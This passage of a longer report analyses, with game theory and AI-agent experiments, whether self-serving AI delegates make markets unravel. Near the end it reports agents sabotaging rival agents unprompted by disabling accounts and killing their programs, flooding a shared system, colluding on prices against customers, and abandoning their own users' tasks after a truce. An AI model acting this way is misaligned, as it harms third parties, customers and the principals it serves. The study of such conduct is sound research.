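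AI models can also miss the better outcome. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 on written high-stakes scenarios, such as military escalation, with each model playing both sides. The models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 57% of the stag hunts, compared with 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 77% of the games of chicken. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in only 31% of the stag hunts, compared with 59% of the prisoner's dilemmas.

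Assurances that would help in a stag hunt can do harm in chicken. When Cobben and colleagues added binding agreements to games of chicken, the share in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 38%. Non-binding messages raised it to 26%. Models that predicted the other side would give way often did not give way themselves.

Repeated dealings can turn a dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose the ten principals in the original example choose their delegates afresh each round, and after any breach all of them use self-serving delegates forever. A principal who commits the first breach gets 13 instead of 10 in that round, but 4 instead of 10 in every later one. If each round counts one third as much as the round before, because the principal is impatient or the dealings may end, the later losses add up to 6 × (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …) = 3, which equals the gain from the breach. Cooperation therefore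 holds if the next round counts at least one third as much as this one. But everyone must be able to detect a breach, and choosing self-serving delegates in every round is still an equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) also warn in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that this kind of cooperation can be brittle. They cite simulations in which news of a defection took time to spread through a social network, and gradual changes in conditions made cooperation collapse abruptly from everyone to no one.

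### Are most dealings dilemmas?

Conitzer and Oesterheld use the prisoner's dilemma as their main example of how AI agents can fail one another, and they show that a simple game can produce a similar result. Two agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus 4 if its part is worse or 2 if the parts are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The other then gains by dropping to 5, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, with a payoff of 2 each.

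Without the bonus, this would be an assurance game, and two agents at quality 7 would have no reason to change. With enough quality levels between 0 and 7, even a tiny bonus leads to the same collapse. An advantage too small to matter in a single deal could therefore determine which delegates survive. Conitzer's slides raise the possibility that people's limited reasoning protects them from such spirals, and AI delegates may not share those limits.

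Skyrms argues in *The Stag Hunt* that philosophers have paid too much attention to the dilemma, and that many apparent dilemmas are stag hunts once people take future dealings into account. Schelling likewise denies that the dilemma is special among situations in which uncoordinated choices turn out badly. Their reasoning applies well to firms whose delegates deal with each other every week, but much less well to diners who lose a table to someone's AI assistant, because they may never deal with that person again and they have no joint gain to lose.

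Nobody has counted how often each game occurs in real dealings between delegates. Cobben and colleagues came closest, by having a language model, GPT-5.1, list every game that could plausibly describe each of 1,612 entries in a repository of AI risks. It found real strategic interaction in 604 entries and matched each of those to three games on average, so a description of a risk seldom settles which game it is. The finished benchmark contains 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts, but GPT-5.1 wrote each scenario to fit a game chosen in advance, so these figures don't measure how often each game occurs. The scenarios do spell out the consequences of each choice, and two people who independently classified 30 of them agreed on 26. Much of the disagreement about delegates may therefore be about payoffs that no one has measured.

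Observing what principals choose would not be enough to identify the game either. Schelling begins his article with ice-hockey players who went without helmets. Some believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma. Another said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't", which sounds more like an assurance game. Players with either motive would go without helmets. In the same way, a market full of self-serving delegates could be a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game in the worse of its two equilibria.

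To tell these games apart, researchers would have to compare what the two kinds of delegate earn in at least two markets, one where most other delegates are cooperative and one where most are self-serving. If the self-serving delegate earns more in both, premise 2 holds for that task. The task is an assurance game if the self-serving delegate earns more only among other self-serving delegates, and chicken if it earns more only among cooperative ones. Bargaining experiments with AI delegates supply some of these figures. The comparison should also cover whole relationships, because a delegate that wins one deal may lose its principal the next one.

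If principals use one delegate for everything, even an accurate count of dilemmas would not settle whether a market unravels. Suppose half of the ten principals' dealings have the dilemma payoffs and half the assurance payoffs. A cooperative delegate then brings an average of 1.5m + 0.5 and a self-serving one m + 4, which moves the tipping point from 4 to 7. Universal cooperation remains an equilibrium if dilemmas make up less than five eighths of all dealings. At 60% it would still be an equilibrium, but if one principal switched to a self-serving delegate, all the others would follow. Principals who can pick a different delegate for each task would choose self-serving ones for the dilemmas but could still keep cooperative ones for the rest.

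## How other parties respond to the delegate one chooses

Premise 3 is that other parties do not treat a principal differently because of the delegate it sends. Economists who study strategic delegation assume the opposite. Strategic delegation means choosing an agent whose aims differ from one's own because of how other parties will respond to it. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, trace the idea back at least to Schelling (1960). A binding, public contract with a third party can commit people to something they would not otherwise do when the time came. For example, someone who would give in to a low offer can send an agent who is paid only for refusing it.

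### Sellers that choose quantities

In the 1980s John Vickers, Steven Sklivas, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd modelled markets in which each firm's owner first sets a manager's pay and the managers then compete. The owner (the principal) wants only profit, but may earn more of it by paying the manager (the delegate) for sales as well as profit.

Take two firms that make the same product at no cost. Their managers choose the quantities q1 and q2, and the product then sells for 120 − q1 − q2. A manager who wants only profit makes 60 units minus half the other firm's output. If both managers want only profit, each makes 40 units, the price is 40, and each firm earns 1,600.

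Owner 1 now publicly promises her manager a bonus of 30 for every unit sold. She can reduce his salary by the expected bonus, so the bonus changes his aim without costing her anything. Manager 1 expands to 60 units and manager 2 cuts back to 30. The price falls to 30, and the firms earn 1,800 and 900.

Owner 1 gains only because manager 2 cuts production. If manager 2 had stayed at 40 units, manager 1 would have produced 55, the price would have dropped to 25, and firm 1 would have earned 1,375, less than it earned without the bonus.

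Owner 2 can also offer a bonus. Each owner's best bonus is 30 minus a quarter of the other's, so both settle on 24.

| Bonus per unit | Units made | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 and 40 | 40 | 1,600 and 1,600 |
| 30 from owner 1 only | 60 and 30 | 30 | 1,800 and 900 |
| 24 from both owners | 48 and 48 | 24 | 1,152 and 1,152 |

The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma even though premise 3 is false. In the example with ten principals, the others' hostile reaction hurt a principal who switched to a self-serving delegate. Here the other side gives way, which benefits the owner who sends the more aggressive manager.

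Customers benefit from this contest because they buy 96 units at a price of 24 instead of 80 units at 40. They gain 1,408 while the two owners together lose 896, so the unraveling makes society as a whole better off.

### Sellers that choose prices

The result reverses if the managers set prices for products that differ somewhat. Suppose each firm sells 120 units, minus 2 for every unit of its own price, plus 1 for every unit of its rival's. A manager who wants only profit charges 30 plus a quarter of the rival's price, so two such managers each charge 40, sell 80 units and earn 3,200.

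An owner in this market gains from a manager who competes less aggressively. If owner 1 deducts about 5.4 from her manager's pay for every unit sold, the manager raises his price to 42.9, and the rival follows to 40.7. Firm 1's profit rises to 3,214, and the rival's rises even more, to 3,315. When both owners choose the deduction that suits them best, about 5.5 per unit, prices rise to about 43.6 and profits to about 3,330 each.

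The two markets differ in how a rival responds. Quantities in the first market are strategic substitutes, which means that when one firm produces more, the other does best by producing less. Each extra unit from firm 1 leads firm 2 to make half a unit less, so an owner wants a delegate whose behavior leads rivals to cut their output. Prices in the second market are strategic complements, which means that when one firm raises its price, the other does best by raising its own. An owner in that market wants a delegate that keeps its price high, because rivals will then raise theirs.

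This restraint raises prices, which costs customers about 569 in total, roughly twice the 264 the owners gain. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same contrast in a general model. When owners choose incentives strategically, firms that set quantities behave more like perfect competitors, and firms that set prices behave more like a cartel. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, add that owners stay closer to paying for profit alone when they are unsure of their costs as they write the contract, though less so if the two firms' costs tend to move together.

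Evidence that real owners behave this way is weaker than the theory. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (Chopin, 2000) estimated how executives' pay depended on sales and profits, and the results did not confirm the model's predictions. The effects varied widely between firms and industries, although most firms rewarded higher profits.

Haggling resembles the quantity market when deadlock is a serious risk, because a delegate known to hold out gives the other side a reason to concede. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested this in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* with people who could commit themselves before receiving an offer. The participants used commitments to their advantage, but less than theory predicts. Exchanging information is closer to the price market if a delegate that reveals what its principal cares about makes it worthwhile for the other side to do the same.

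### Consideration for rivals and for customers

Paying a delegate for sales sets its disposition indirectly. In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001), owners set it directly by choosing how much weight the manager gives to the rival firm's profit. This weight is λ, with the rival as the only other party. It can be negative, in which case the manager will give up some of their own firm's profit to reduce the rival's.

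In the price market, both owners choose λ = 1/3, prices rise to 45 and each firm earns 3,375. If the same firms, with the same customers, choose quantities instead, both owners choose λ = −1/5, but prices and profits are the same. Without strategic delegation, each firm would have earned 3,200 by setting prices or 3,456 by setting quantities, so delegation raises profits when firms set prices and lowers them when firms set quantities. Miller and Pazgal prove the equivalence for linear demand and constant unit costs, assuming managers know each other's incentives. They extend it to other kinds of demand if owners have enough control over what their managers do.

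A self-serving delegate (λ = 0) is therefore not the owner's best choice in either market. The unraveling argument usually compares it with a cooperative delegate, and the next table does the same, using λ = 1/3 for the cooperative delegate and again counting only the rival's profit. The entries show the owner's profit, with the better choice against each kind of rival in bold.

| Own delegate | Quantities, rival λ = 0 | Quantities, rival λ = 1/3 | Prices, rival λ = 0 | Prices, rival λ = 1/3 |
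|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | **1,600** | **2,025** | 3,200 | 3,347 |
| λ = 1/3 | 1,350 | 1,728 | **3,213** | **3,375** |

In the quantity market, where the products are identical, the self-serving delegate is the dominant choice, although both owners would earn more with cooperative ones. For the owners, this market is therefore a clear example of the unraveling argument. In the price market, the cooperative delegate is dominant, so competition does not drive it out. However, its advantage is less than 1% of profit, which a small extra cost of using it could cancel.

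Helmut Bester and Werner Güth reached a similar result in 1998 with a model in which preferences evolve and nobody chooses a delegate. People with different degrees of altruism meet in pairs, each knowing the other's preferences, and the types that earn more become more common. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, altruism is stable in this model when each side's higher activity benefits the other, and Bolle and Possajennikov later extended the model to show that spite can be stable when higher activity does harm. In *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, a Japanese review of the original article, 鵜野 stresses that whether altruists or egoists do better also depends on whether their actions are strategic complements or substitutes. The price market favours altruism on both counts, because a higher price sends customers to the rival and leads the rival to charge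 more.

But this altruism extends only to the other player. Suppose a manager in the price market also gives one-third weight to what customers gain or lose. Against a self-serving rival, he earns his owner 3,124, while a self-serving manager would earn 3,200. Against a rival as considerate as himself, he earns 2,939 instead of 3,029. Competition in this market therefore removes consideration for customers, who can respond only by buying less or buying elsewhere, but preserves it for a rival who can return it. Many of the people AI delegates could harm are in the same position as the customers, such as the diners who find every table reserved.

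### When nobody can see the choice

These results depend on rivals seeing the delegate's incentives before they act. If owner 1 in the quantity market keeps the bonus she offers secret, manager 2 keeps making 40 units and she earns 1,375. Her best secret choice is a manager who wants only profit. Since owner 2 is in the same position, both firms return to earning 1,600. Secrecy keeps the owners in this market from hiring ever more aggressive managers, but in the price market it prevents them from gaining through mutual restraint.

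Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved more generally that contracts outsiders cannot observe leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game unchanged. The theorem assumes everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of getting an agent to serve the principal, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences about income and effort.

Human managers seldom meet these conditions, as Katz points out. They dislike risk and hard work, and the contract terms that deal with this can also commit them in their dealings with rivals. A loyal AI delegate has no income to protect and no effort to avoid, so it is closer to the case where the theorem applies. But a supplier's fixed rules may also create commitments. If everyone knows that a model will not make false threats, its users cannot undo that commitment with private instructions.

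Even a public choice of delegate no longer influences rivals if the principal can revise it secretly. Suppose owner 1 announces the bonus of 30, manager 2 responds by cutting back to 30 units, and owner 1 then secretly cancels the bonus. Her manager's best quantity is now 45, and she earns 2,025 instead of 1,800. A rival who expects this would not cut back. Renegotiating a manager's contract takes some time and effort, but a principal can rewrite an AI agent's instructions in seconds.

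Koçkesen and Ok show that delegation can still matter if the other side sees that there is a delegate but not the delegate's contract. In their example, a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives $5 to the proposer and $1 to the responder, or a high offer, which gives $1 to the proposer and $5 to the responder. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person accepts the low offer, because $1 is better than nothing. She could instead hire a tough agent, who earns a fee only by refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. If the proposer can read that contract, he makes the high offer, and the responder gains as long as hiring the agent costs her less than $4 in total.

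If the proposer cannot read the contract, he has to guess whether the agent is tough or weak. A weak agent earns the fee by accepting any offer. The high offer is sure to leave the proposer $1, and the low offer leaves him $5 if it is accepted, so he does better with the low offer if he thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the agent is weak. One equilibrium therefore has a tough agent and a high offer, and another has no agent and a low offer. Koçkesen and Ok consider the first more plausible, because nobody would pay for an agent who accepts what they would have accepted themselves. They prove a version of this for a large class of games in which one side can delegate, the cost is low enough and nobody renegotiates the contract.

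Their inference is less convincing for AI delegates, which cost little and which people use to save time. The presence of one therefore reveals almost nothing about its instructions. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also find cases where delegation benefits the person who delegates even though outsiders cannot see it. The benefit depends on whether the delegate receives incentives or direct instructions, whether the game can be repeated, and how likely outsiders are to discover the delegation.

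Visible delegates can also support cooperation in a game played only once. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites 1991 work by Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showing that delegates can turn a wide range of outcomes into equilibria of such a game.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, asked which preferences survive in the long run if people meet at random and play a two-person game. Each person acts on their own preferences, which may differ from the material payoffs, but the payoffs determine which preferences spread. The model fits a market in which principals copy whichever delegates have earned the most. The answer depends on what the players can see:

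- If they see each other's preferences, only an efficient outcome can be stable. In a prisoner's dilemma, that excludes mutual defection.
- If they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Every strict equilibrium, meaning one where anyone who changed course alone would lose by it, is also stable. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium, and so is hunting hare in a stag hunt.

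Dekel and colleagues show that, for outcomes in which nobody randomises, these conclusions hold almost unchanged when people can nearly always, or hardly ever, see each other's preferences. The exception is that an inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable when preferences are hidden may become unstable once there is any chance of seeing them. A small chance may therefore be enough to destabilise a bad equilibrium in an assurance game, but it does not make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Robert Frank's model, in which others can partly detect honesty, covers the range between these extremes.

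How well premise 3 holds in a market depends on whether other parties can see a delegate's disposition. When they cannot, the premise is close to true, and a prisoner's dilemma between delegates ends as the unraveling argument predicts. When they can, the outcome depends on whether they yield to an aggressive delegate, respond in kind to a considerate one, or refuse to deal with a self-serving one.

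### Models of AI delegates

Research on AI delegates has covered only parts of this problem. Sourbut and colleagues extended their distinction between control and cooperation into four measures. Two measure each agent's loyalty and competence, the two sources of control problems. The other two measure how similar the agents' preferences are and how well the agents as a group avoid the losses that conflicting preferences cause.

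Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible. The limit is the sum of terms for disloyal agents, incompetent agents and failures to cooperate, plus a remainder that reflects conflicting preferences and how differently agents and principals weigh the stakes. In simulations, they raised one measure at a time while holding the other three at 0.9 out of 1, generating 25 random games at each setting with about ten outcomes per game. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure, and preferences mattered more than competence in these small games.

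The theorem shows where a loss comes from once the agents are in place. Premise 3 is about how principals respond to each other's choice of agents, which Sourbut and colleagues say is not their focus.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the choice of delegate as a game in which each principal designs an AI agent by picking its model, instructions and tools. The payoffs are what the agents then earn from interacting with one another. In their first example, a contract negotiation, each player chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. Player 2 also decides whether to add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the negotiation more efficient but shifts bargaining power to player 2. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

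| Player 2's choice | Player 1: expensive model | Player 1: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive model, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap model, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Expensive model with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap model with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The cheap model is dominant for player 1, and the cheap model with the tool is dominant for player 2, so they each get 3.90. Both would get more if they used expensive models and no tool. If a platform banned the tool, the players would still choose cheap models, but player 1 would get 4.62 and player 2 would get slightly less than before, 3.85. The total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47.

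Madmon and Tennenholtz also discuss payments as a milder remedy than a ban. In this example, a fee of 0.06 for using the tool would be enough, since the tool is worth only 0.05 to player 2 when player 1 has the cheap model. With such a small margin, the result depends heavily on the numbers, which come from formulas chosen for illustration. The example proves that choices of AI agents can form a prisoner's dilemma, but it gives no evidence of how often they do. The players also choose only between agents of different cost and ability, not how considerate an agent should be.

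Huang and colleagues focus on disposition and ask whether good contracts could make considerate agents unnecessary. In their example, two firms' AI agents develop software together. A contract can require each agent to contribute, but it cannot require high effort if nobody can observe how hard the agents work. Their theorem assumes that contracts cannot distinguish between some situations that call for different actions, and that in some of these situations the best joint outcome is not an equilibrium for self-interested agents. Every such contract then falls short of the best possible joint payoff. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so its importance depends on how many real contracts satisfy them. The best joint outcome can become an equilibrium if the agents give enough weight to the total payoff.

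Huang and colleagues then tested five language models in prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts with a hidden choice of effort. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's. Even when computer code enforced the contracts, the self-interested agents averaged only 39% in the prisoner's dilemmas and the prosocial agents almost 100%, where 100% is the best joint result. In the stag hunts, the averages were 32% and 98%. Without the hidden choice of effort, the gap shrank to 16 points in both games, a difference that could be due to chance.

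The theory gives every agent the same λ, and these figures compare pairs of self-interested agents with pairs of prosocial ones. Someone who accepts the unraveling argument would expect the prosocial pairs to do better. The argument depends on what happens to a principal who switches alone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that a single self-interested agent can make cooperation collapse, and that it gains relative to the others while it is the only self-interested agent.

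One suggestion is that agents could inspect each other's code for prosociality before agreeing to work together. Knowing which model the other side uses would not be enough, because instructions can change how it behaves. Huang and colleagues estimated λ, on a scale where 1 means weighing everyone equally, from how five models played without special instructions. It was about 0.8 for GPT-4o and close to zero for the other four. But in prisoner's dilemmas without contracts, instructions alone moved the average result from 0% to more than 99%. An inspection would therefore have to cover the agent's instructions as well as the model, and the principal would have to be unable to change them until the deal was complete.

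## Do self-serving AI delegates earn more? Experiments in bargaining and trade

Several experiments with AI agents that bargain and trade bear on premise 2, the claim that a self-serving delegate always earns its principal more. The experiments measure three different quantities that are easy to confuse.

The gain from switching alone is what one principal gets by changing to a self-serving delegate while the others keep theirs. Premise 2 is only about this gain. In the ten-principal example, it is always 3, while each principal loses 6 when all switch. A more capable model may bring a separate gain by spotting more trades or timing its offers better, whatever weight it gives to others. The example doesn't include that gain because all ten delegates are equally skilled.

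Many of the experiments also vary how hard an agent pushes for a better price (its toughness) rather than its disposition. The two overlap only partly, since a cooperative delegate can still haggle hard.

### Tough instructions and stronger models in Project Deal

In December 2025, for Project Deal, Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had $100 to spend, and the agents traded without consulting anyone. With more than 500 items listed, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals counted.

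Anthropic ran this market alongside three copies, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The four markets produced 782 deals. Random assignment makes the comparison of models a true experiment. The comparison of instructions is weaker because participants chose their own. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews to identify participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining, and compared them with everyone else.

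The table gives the estimated effects. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Aggressive instructions | Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sells | +5.2 percentage points (p = 0.43) | +6.6 percentage points (p = 0.057) |
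| Price received as seller | about +$1, allowing for asking prices (p = 0.275) | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) |
| Price paid as buyer | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) |

Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so two or three dollars is a sizeable difference. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 in one of the mixed markets, and Haiku sold the same ruby for $35 in the other.

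Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but most of that difference disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for the asking prices sellers had named in their interviews, which were about $26 higher for the aggressive sellers. The adjustment is right if these sellers owned more valuable things. But hard bargainers also commonly start with a high price, and if these sellers were doing that, the adjustment removes part of what they earned by bargaining hard. Opening prices can matter a lot. When selling the ruby, Opus asked $60 and several interested buyers bid it up, while Haiku asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down.

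The lack of a significant effect does not prove that instructions made no difference. The p-value for aggressive buyers implies a 95% range from paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.50 more, which easily includes a discount as large as the one Opus obtained. For aggressive sellers, the range runs from earning about $0.80 less to earning about $2.70 more, which just includes the $2.68 that Opus gained. Project Deal found no benefit from toughness, but 69 people were too few to rule out a benefit as large as the stronger model's. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that the way people instruct their agents does affect the results.

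One possible explanation is that the market offered little for an aggressive agent to exploit. The participants were colleagues, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Most deals were also plain haggling over price, and few would have resembled the invented dispute over the bike's latch, where an agent's disposition matters more. Poor instruction-following is an unlikely explanation, because when one participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent kept this up through its sales and purchases.

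The stronger model's advantage came largely at the other party's expense. A seller who upgrades from Haiku to Opus receives $2.68 more from the buyer. If the buyer upgrades too, the price falls by $2.45, leaving the seller only 23 cents ahead. Price gains of this kind nearly vanish once everyone has upgraded, without anyone becoming less considerate.

Haiku's users did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. This is a problem for premise 1, because principals who cannot notice a gain of two or three dollars have no reason to change delegates for it. However, a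 supplier with records of thousands of deals could detect the gain and advertise it.

### Assigned instructions in Project Swap

Project Swap was a more controlled sequel in which Anthropic set the agents' instructions itself. Each participant brought in a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their reading tastes and sent an agent to a trading floor to swap the book for a better one. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could score how well the agents represented their preferences.

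After a five-minute chat, an agent's own ranking of the ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded. This limits what a self-serving disposition can earn, because a ruthless agent that misjudges its principal's taste will bargain hard for the wrong book.

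Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. This is a clear improvement on Project Deal, because the people and books stayed the same and so neither can explain differences between runs. The model an agent ran on again affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did.

Ruthless instructions may still raise earnings, even if by only a fraction of what a better model adds. Premise 2 could then be true, because a small advantage can be enough, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's service-quality game. But ruthless instructions would have to give an advantage both when most other agents were ruthless and when most were cooperative.

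Differences between models may also come partly from disposition. When Haiku accepts $35 for a ruby, it may have misjudged what buyers would pay, or it may be more willing to please them. Huang and colleagues, for example, estimated a far higher λ for GPT-4o than for the other models they tested. To isolate capability, an experiment would have to compare models that give the same weight to the other side's interests.

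### Warmth and dominance in a negotiation competition

A much larger set of bargaining data comes from a competition in which people submitted written instructions, or prompts, for AI agents that then negotiated with one another. Vaccaro and colleagues collected more than 180,000 of these negotiations (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). They had the model GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised dominance, and they scored warmth in a similar way.

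Some scenarios were distributive, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses, as in haggling over a single price. Others were integrative, meaning that the two sides had several issues to settle and different priorities among them, so they could increase their combined gains by each giving way on what mattered less to them.

Warmth was crucial to success. Vaccaro and colleagues compare this with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which "nice" programs, those that were never the first to defect, did best. Dominance helped agents claim more of the value within the agreements they reached, but it had no significant effect on the other outcomes, such as how much value the two sides created together or how the counterpart felt about the negotiation.

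An agent's average earnings equal the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal, times the average joint gain per deal, times the share the agent takes. Dominance raises that share. In the bike example, the two sides have a joint gain of $40 to divide. An agent that takes half and closes 90% of its negotiations averages $18. One that takes 60% gets $24 per deal, so it earns more on average if it closes more than 75%. If dominance doesn't affect the deal rate or the joint gain, it raises earnings, and the competition gives premise 2 some support. But a reduction in either could be too small to be statistically significant and still cancel part of the gain from a larger share.

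The success of warmth is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it may seem. Warmth and dominance are separate scales, so a prompt can ask for both a friendly tone and a firm price. A self-serving agent has reason to be friendly if friendliness brings in deals. Being friendly does not require a higher λ, because an agent can ask about someone's day and praise their taste without giving up anything. If warmth is what raises earnings, competition will produce pleasant agents, but they may or may not be considerate.

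These are also correlations across prompts that different people wrote. Someone who thinks to ask for warmth may write better instructions in other ways too. And each agent faced only the opponents that other entrants designed, so the results cover one mix of opponents. A dominant agent might do worse against mostly dominant opponents, as in the game of chicken.

### When everyone sends an agent

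People can send a loyal agent without hurting anyone else. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips. The value of each colour varied between players, and nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one was picked at random to make the trade. The game lasted nine turns.

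Everyone played three such games, each with a different form of help from the same AI model. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on the player's own draft, and a Delegate made the moves itself. Players could decline the help on any turn. Only access to the Delegate significantly increased a group's total gains. With the Advisor and the Coach, players often ignored or edited the AI's proposals and drifted back to the trades people make without help. Yet 44% of participants liked the Advisor best, and only 19% preferred the Delegate.

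When some players used the Delegate, those who played without help gained 21.6% more. In the terms of the ten-principal example, h was negative, because each delegate raised other people's payoffs. The rules of the game explain much of this. A player can gain only through a swap that someone else accepts, so even a selfish agent has to look for offers that benefit the other side. Players had no move like reserving every table in town. A third player can still lose a chance to trade, but in this game the better proposals more than made up for it.

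Zhu and colleagues compare AI agents with people rather than self-serving agents with cooperative ones, so the experiment doesn't settle premise 2. It does show that the baseline matters, because principals who replace their own clumsy bargaining with self-serving agents may all end up better off than before, even if cooperative agents would have served them better.

Other experiments show losses. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared groups in which each user had their own agent with groups in which one agent served everyone. It used four simulated settings in which users had to share things such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. The groups with separate agents did worse in all four, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

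A single agent for everyone resembles a set of delegates with λ = 1 that also share all their information. The gap between a single agent and separate delegates therefore combines the effects of divided loyalty and poor communication. Some agents did override other users' requests, as one would expect of self-serving delegates. But in the food orders, Paliskara and colleagues fixed more failures by blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages than by rerunning the order. Not reading messages is carelessness, which doesn't benefit the agent's principal. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped.

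Anthropic's August 2026 study of groups of agents contains a more extreme case. Agents managing queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth had no way to coordinate, and they began sending requests up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. They did badly when they all behaved this way. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. An agent that floods the system while the others hold back would probably get more jobs through, as premise 2 requires, but we can't tell how many more from a run in which all the agents flood it.

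The same difficulty affects the repeated prisoner's dilemma in that study. The agents, who could talk to each other, settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced everyone's reward. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so experimenters rarely see what happens to a lone defector or a lone cooperator unless they create one deliberately.

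In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals without any user asking them to, for example by disabling their accounts or writing scripts that repeatedly shut down their programs. Like self-serving delegates, the agents pursued their principals' goals and ignored the cost to others.

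In some runs, one agent locked the others out. In others, all but one gave up, leaving the last agent in control. Sometimes the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and agreed on a truce. With some models, many runs never settled. This looks like a game of chicken, because a persistent agent wins against one that gives way, while two persistent agents keep destroying each other's work. But the runs don't measure the payoffs of chicken, since all three agents were copies of the same model and nobody had assigned one of them to be more considerate.

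A truce could also leave a principal worse off. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents held a contest over whose version of the program performed best. The losers then handed the program over to the winner and abandoned what their own users had asked for. A user who saw only the result might well prefer an agent that had refused to concede.

More capable agents were not reliably more considerate. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and made peace afterwards. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action faster. A principal who upgrades to a stronger model may therefore get one that is more or less considerate than the last.

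### Sellers that cooperate against their customers

The price-fixing agents in the same study were all self-serving, yet they avoided a price war, which one agent wrote "just burns everyone's margin". This complicates any test that scores delegates by how well they get on with one another, because self-serving delegates can also score well.

An invented example shows how this could pay. Suppose three sellers, each with a cost of 10 per unit, agree on a price of 15 and equally share 30 customers who buy one unit each. Each seller earns 10 × 5 = 50 a round. A delegate that also cared about customers might cut its price to 14, win all 30 customers and earn 120 that round. If the other two then matched its price, it would earn 40 in every later round. It would gain 70 at first and lose 10 a round afterwards, so after more than seven later rounds, its principal would have been better off with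 a delegate that kept to the agreement.

Customers would save at least 30 in every round, but they are not among the principals whose payoffs the experiment counts. If researchers record only the sellers' profits, they will find that cooperation is profitable and may conclude that premise 2 is false, when in fact the sellers would be profiting because their delegates ignore the people they harm. To test the premise fairly, researchers have to classify delegates by the weight they give to everyone affected, and then compare what their principals earn.

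### A payoff for every pairing of delegates

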